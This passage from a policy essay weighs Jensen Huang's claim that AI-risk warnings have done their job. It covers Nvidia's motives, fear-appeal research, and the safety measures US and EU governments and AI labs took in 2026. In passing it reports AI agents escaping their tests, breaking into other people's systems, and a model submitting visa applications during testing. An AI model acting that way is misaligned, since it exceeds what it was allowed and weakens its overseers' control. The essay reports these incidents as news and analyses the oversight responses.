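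Nvidia also supplies chips to the labs whose leaders Huang criticizes, and he would like to supply Anthropic with many more. Anthropic has mostly trained and run its models on chips from Google and Amazon, which were early investors in the company. Huang told Patel that Anthropic accounted for all the growth in Google's AI chips, and he blamed himself for not investing in Anthropic in time.

Huang has since invested heavily in customers, and in the April interview he defended putting $30 billion into OpenAI. Critics call such deals circular because the customer can spend the money on Nvidia's chips. Mowshowitz puts Nvidia's profit margin above 70%. If OpenAI spent all $30 billion on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia would spend at most about $9 billion to supply them and would own $30 billion of OpenAI shares. The deal isn't quite that good while chips are scarce, because Nvidia could have sold those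 chips to someone else for cash.

Huang replied, to laughter at the Goldman Sachs conference, "We put in one, and a hundred comes back in." He was exaggerating, since at that ratio $30 billion would bring back $3 trillion, more than six years of Nvidia's sales at the latest rate. His point was that nearly all the money spent on chips comes from others. But Nvidia's investments complicate his theory about motives, because if frightening talk makes a lab more valuable, Nvidia profits too as a shareholder.

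### China and the White House

Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, and the Trump administration has let it resume exports of some of them. The argument about AI's dangers matters a great deal to these sales, because selling the chips is ordinary trade if AI is an ordinary technology, but closer to selling arms if AI could produce weapons or escape control.

In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang argued that America benefits most when the world builds its AI on American technology. At the hearing he defended selling older generations of chips to China where the government allows it. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called that "totally unacceptable".

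Mowshowitz raises a different objection, that as long as Nvidia can't meet demand, every chip it sells in China is one an American buyer goes without. By that reasoning, Nvidia doesn't need China for this year's sales. Its interest there is long-term, because it wants Chinese developers to keep writing programs for its chips instead of a Chinese competitor's. Huang's view of China therefore suits his company. Amodei's view suits his too, because the export controls he wants the United States to maintain would protect Anthropic from Chinese labs.

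Huang also has unusual access to decision-makers. Besides praising Trump, he told Axios in July that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was one of several "incredible people" around the president. Lutnick's department was investigating possible export violations involving Nvidia's chips. At the December hearing, Huang disclosed that Trump had phoned him twice during his brief absence from his job as Nvidia's chief executive. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board about Huang's return.

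None of this proves that friendship produced the export decision, since Trump has his own reasons for wanting American companies to sell more. Huang also doesn't always get his way. Amodei wrote that after the White House lunch in September, the administration's accord with the AI companies supported outside evaluators inside the labs, much as he had proposed. Congress has been less friendly. Senators of both parties questioned Huang about smuggling, Nvidia's sales to a Singapore company called Megaspeed, and his undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives. Elizabeth Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat, accused him of boosting profits "by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer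 it thought would divert them, and a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing.

### What a motive can show

People on both sides tend to treat a motive as a refutation, which it isn't. Someone who is paid to say a thing may be saying something true. What the payment changes is how much a listener can learn from hearing them say it, and that depends on a ratio:

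chance of saying it if it is true ÷ chance of saying it if it is false.

Suppose a listener thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. An impartial expert would make the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The expert is four times as likely to make the claim if it is true, so hearing it should raise the listener's confidence from 50% to 80%. A salesman would make the claim 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. That is only about 1.2 times as likely, so the listener's confidence should rise only to 54%. The listener has learned very little from the salesman and has to look at the evidence.

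An admission against the speaker's own interest is strong evidence. If a salesman would admit to a fault 60% of the time when it existed and 2% of the time when it didn't, his admission should raise a listener's confidence that the fault exists from 50% to 97%.

Huang's "0% chance" is a salesman's claim. The head of Nvidia would probably play down the danger whether it was small or large, so his statement is very weak evidence that it is small. His admission about smuggling is good evidence that the smuggling is real, because it strengthens the case for the controls that Nvidia dislikes. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the senators. The admission would be stronger evidence if he had volunteered it earlier, because by December he was under oath and the press had already reported on the subject.

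Amodei gives up little by supporting export controls, because they hinder his competitors. His position on liability is a greater sacrifice, since it would leave Anthropic open to lawsuits even when it had followed every rule, and Anthropic has also delayed training its next model. He says in the November essay that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but this is his own account and he gives no figure. These sacrifices are evidence that he means what he says about the risk, but weaker evidence that he is right, because nobody is in a position to know whether AI will cause a catastrophe, whereas Huang is well placed to know about smuggling.

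Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, thinks Huang is both self-interested and sincere. "You can't ignore that he's talking his own book," Gordon told Bomey, using a trader's phrase for recommending what you already own. But he also thinks Huang is "genuinely a techno-optimist", and that Huang would be more believable if he spent more time explaining why people should be less afraid.

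Mowshowitz owns Nvidia shares and is much harder on Huang, but he too concludes that Huang doesn't believe superintelligence is coming. His best evidence is that Huang missed the chance to invest early in Anthropic. Huang was short of cash at the time, but he also assumed that ordinary venture capital would be enough for Anthropic, because he didn't grasp how much computing power it would need. If he had secretly expected AI to become as powerful as Amodei did, he would have had a strong reason to find the money.

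## Have the warnings done their job?

As The News International paraphrased him in July, Huang thinks the warnings about AI have done their job because the public has now heard about the technology's power. Whether he is right depends on whether the warnings were meant only to inform people or also to protect them. A flood warning, for example, protects a town only if people believe it and somebody then reduces the danger, perhaps by moving families uphill or raising the river wall.

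Huang is right that the public has heard the warnings. With 73% of Americans at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, few can have missed them. The people who are still warning want action. Benton wants the labs to report accidents and let outsiders check their work, and the employees who signed the July letter wanted the means to slow AI down. Huang's claim is therefore compatible with Benton's view that most of the work remains.

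It is harder to judge whether people believe the warnings. Many voters tell pollsters that extinction is likely, but hardly any rank AI among their main political concerns. The warnings can still succeed without persuading everybody, just as a flood warning can succeed if it persuades only the engineer who controls the sluice gates. For AI, the people in that position are a few hundred legislators, officials, executives and researchers.

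### What frightening messages do

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change people's behaviour by showing them a threat they face. Psychologists have studied fear appeals since the 1950s, mostly in health campaigns. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes a 1953 study in which Janis and Feshbach identified three ways that people defend themselves against an alarming message. Some stop paying attention, some turn against the person delivering it, and some forget it or play down the danger.

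In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), communication researcher Kim Witte tried to explain when people do this and when they protect themselves. In Witte's extended parallel process model, people first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or remote, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they ask whether the recommended step would work and whether they could manage it. If they answer yes to both, they try to control the danger. Otherwise, they try to control their fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

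*Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* applies the model to students deciding whether to get the HPV vaccine. A student who fears cancer may book an appointment if the vaccine is available on campus, but has more reason to stop reading if they doubt that it works.

The largest test of fear appeals, a meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues called *Appealing to Fear* (2015), pooled 248 independent samples with 27,372 people in total. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. The average person who saw one therefore scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group (50% would mean no effect). The effect was larger when the message also told people how to protect themselves.

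Tannenbaum's team found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, even when they came without advice about what to do. This counts against the part of Witte's model that predicts avoidance, and against Huang's view that frightening people does harm in itself. An older theory, which *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* describes as an inverted U, would support his view better, because it implies that some fear helps but too much doesn't.

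Researchers still disagree about whether fear appeals work. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, Kok and colleagues concluded that they work only in very rare cases, and several other groups published replies. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work.

There is much better evidence that fear changes minds than that it changes what people do, partly because researchers measure behaviour far less often. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. In the only study that measured behaviour, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a frightening message, and the message made no difference to how many got vaccinated. This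 is only one study, and *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* cites a meta-analysis that found positive effects on health behaviour.

### From vaccines to AI

A person can get a tetanus vaccination in an afternoon and be much safer, but no one has a similar way to protect themselves from a rogue AI system. An ordinary citizen can write to a senator or join a protest, but this works only if many other people do it too. In Witte's terms, people know they could write the letter but doubt that it would help.

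The people warning about AI also disagree about the remedy, whereas doctors agree that people should have the tetanus vaccine. Bengio tells safety researchers to leave the frontier labs, while Hubinger, who is just as worried, stays at one.

The COVID-19 restrictions are a closer comparison, because authorities asked people to accept limits for everyone's sake. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* cites a study in which people with a more fearful temperament were more willing to accept the restrictions. But those people were also protecting themselves, and the authorities had told them exactly what to do.

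This could explain why, in the British trial, people who read about extinction were much less willing to act than those who read about environmental damage. Extinction is an enormous threat, and readers can do almost nothing about it. But many readers may not have believed in the threat, and the trial can't separate the two explanations.

The model predicts that people with power will respond differently, because they can act on a warning. The same warning that leaves a truck driver feeling helpless could move a senator to write a bill, a chief executive to delay a training run, or a researcher to resign. Nobody has run this experiment on senators, but the prediction fits what happened in the autumn of 2026, when legislators and labs did a good deal and protests against extinction risk stayed tiny.

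In July, Huang distinguished warning people from scaring them by whether the warning was true. Fear-appeal research also suggests testing whether the fear leads to anything useful. Researchers could randomly divide people into four groups. One would get a description of the danger, another a practical step such as backing a particular bill, the third both, and the fourth neither. A month later, the researchers would check who had taken the step.

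Suppose 5% of the people who got neither message wrote to their representative about the bill, as did 5% of those who read only about the danger and 15% of those who read about the danger and a practical step. On its own, the description of the danger scared people without getting more of them to write. To find out whether it helped when combined with the practical step, researchers would look at the group that got only the practical step. If 15% of them also wrote, the fear added nothing, and Huang would be right that campaigners could drop it. If only 8% did, the fear roughly doubled the response.

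A message should pass both tests, because an invented disaster might get people to write to their senators and a true account of a danger might only worry them. Coxon's resignation did badly on the second test, at least with the general public, since Forlini complained that it left people unsettled with nothing to do. Benton's list of demands does better because voters can ask candidates whether they support it.

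### What governments have done

The Trump administration had begun to act before Huang declared the warnings a success. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reported that a June order asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. But companies could decline, and the order gave the government no authority to block a launch, according to *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026).

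After the calls for a slowdown in September, Trump rejected new rules and said existing criminal and civil law could deal with AI, Hong reported. On 19 September he promised an "AI Force", modelled on the Space Force, and an AI "czar". "We will not in any way hinder or stifle the Growth" of the industry, he wrote in the post, which Ma (2026) quotes in *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*. In the same post he again called the danger a hoax, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*.

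The new body was set up within weeks as the Super Intelligence Force. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported on 4 October that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it. In its first action, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, the task force told AI companies to report and fix any rogue behaviour immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare attempt by this administration to exert more power over the companies.

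On 15 October the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers but discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

In early December the White House agreed dates with the six companies that had signed its September accord: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have an independent board committee meet to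 review compliance. The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

Congress has produced stronger proposals but no law. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original FRONTIER Act, which members of the House introduced on 23 July, the day Axios broadcast Huang's interview. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. The Senate had a safety bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a plan from Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence and a "kill switch" bill from John Kennedy. In *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Stanciuc (2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of them.

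By 4 December there were three serious proposals on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Trahan | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
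| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff | Independent organizations | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for harm to third parties, and limits on the pace of development |

The original FRONTIER Act was meant to replace differing state rules with uniform national standards. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The shift may have reduced support. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original bill, has not joined the new one, and Celeste Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three.

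The SAFE AI Act would go furthest towards what the people giving the warnings want. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development, so officials could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the draft on 1 January 2027, those measures would apply from July 2028, about ten months after the end of the period in which Amodei feared a giant botnet.

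The bill is very unlikely to pass by then. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January dies, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Unlike an American auditor under the White House accord, the Commission can act against a company that doesn't cooperate.

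### What companies have done

In November Amodei asked the government to take on powers much like those in the SAFE AI Act. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a power to block risky training. It also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Anthropic adopted a small part of this by itself. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

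In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that models the course of AI development, gave a median estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. A small gain makes sense, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its rivals haven't stopped. The estimate supports Amodei's claim that one lab can't do much by slowing down alone, and it weakens Huang's reply that each lab is free to set its own pace. But it measures only time, and the delay could be worth far more than three days if Anthropic's engineers use it to fix a serious weakness.

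Two labs have also given outside evaluators access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays in publication. These evaluators can publicly report problems but can't stop a training run, so they make people safer only if somebody acts on their findings.

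Nvidia has done more on AI safety than Huang's dismissals might suggest. It sells the Open Agent Safety Platform and, like the other signatories, has promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December. When the platform came out, Huang said that AI's potential for society "will only be realized if we solve AI safety" (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*). This suggests he sees some cause for worry, though saying so could also help Nvidia sell its safety software.

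### How much the warnings caused

A measure that follows a warning may have another cause. In 2026 the most obvious other cause was the series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their tests or broke into other people's systems. A measure's timing can rule out some causes, and its content can help with the rest, because a law written in response to a break-in should look different from one written in response to a forecast.

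Recent warnings did not produce the EU's powers. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the EU adopted it in 2024. Legislators added the rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations, so the warnings of 2023 may have helped bring those rules about, but Amodei's essays and Coxon's resignation came far too late to do so. The original FRONTIER Act also predates the alarm of September 2026, but its sponsors had earlier warnings in mind, since they presented the bill as protection from catastrophic risk.

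The SAFE AI Act is the best evidence that warnings influenced legislators. When an agent hacks a website, lawmakers have reason to demand better containment, incident reports and liability, but no obvious reason to limit how fast AI may help build better AI. The idea of such a limit came from people worried about the future, including the lab employees who asked for ways to pace automated AI development. The mood in Washington had also changed by then. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their bill within days of the September warnings.

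Trump's task force probably owes its existence to the warnings, even though he rejected them. He announced it seven days after Amodei's essay, in a post where he also refused a slowdown. Without public pressure, he would have had little reason to create it that week. But its first order responded to an incident, the visa applications, and required reports of actual misbehaviour.

Of the company measures, the use of outside evaluators has the clearest link to a warning. Amodei proposed them in the same September essay that warned of a botnet, Anthropic let METR in a month later, and OpenAI announced its own arrangement a month after that. OpenAI had also had embarrassing incidents, so both the warning and the incidents probably contributed to its decision.

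Anthropic's training delay looks like an even clearer case because Amodei said no incident had prompted it, but the delay might have happened even if he had never warned the public. He made the decision himself, and his fear probably caused both the warning and the delay. The warning may still have made it easier for him to explain the delay to investors.

The warnings probably influenced Nvidia's platform the least. The company promoted it as a defence against the kind of break-in that OpenAI's agents had carried out. It launched two weeks after Amodei's essay, and engineers rarely build such a product that quickly. The public alarm may have helped Nvidia sell it.

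The warnings have led to action, but as of December almost all of it in the United States was voluntary or still a draft. They also led to some activity that has nothing to do with safety. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump had signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" on the day of the White House accord.

### The case against acting early

Huang would count some of these measures as a harm caused by the warnings. According to Hong, he told CBS that companies should answer to existing law before legislators rush to write new rules for AI. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance similarly chose in September to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

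People who fear a catastrophe may underestimate this objection. Legislators who don't yet understand a danger may regulate the wrong thing. Companies then spend their safety budgets complying with the rule, and the public assumes somebody has dealt with the problem. The White House timetable has a minor version of this fault. Each company must hire its auditor by 31 December but doesn't need minimum standards for its safety controls until a month later, so some auditors may arrive before there are standards to check.

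Suppose a well-aimed rule would prevent one unit of harm a year for the next ten years. A rule written now has a 40% chance of being well aimed, and one written in two years has an 80% chance, because legislators will know more by then. Acting now prevents 0.4 × 10 = 4 units on average, while waiting prevents 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so Huang is right to wait if the harm is spread evenly over the ten years.

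However, if half the harm would fall in the first two years, waiting would prevent only 0.8 × 5 = 4 units, the same as acting now. If more than half fell that early, waiting would be worse. Even if the harm were spread evenly, Congress would prevent more by acting now and correcting the rule after two years than by waiting, for a total of (0.4 × 2) + (0.8 × 8) = 7.2 units. These figures leave out the cost of complying with a bad rule in the meantime, which could reverse the result if it were high.

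The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on how hard a bad law is to correct. Congress has a poor record of correcting laws, and its main law on the privacy of electronic communications dates from 1986. Legislators who want to act early could write in an expiry date, so that the law would lapse unless Congress reviewed the evidence and voted to renew it. They could also start with a duty to report incidents, which is a light burden, and use the reports to decide what the next rule should cover.
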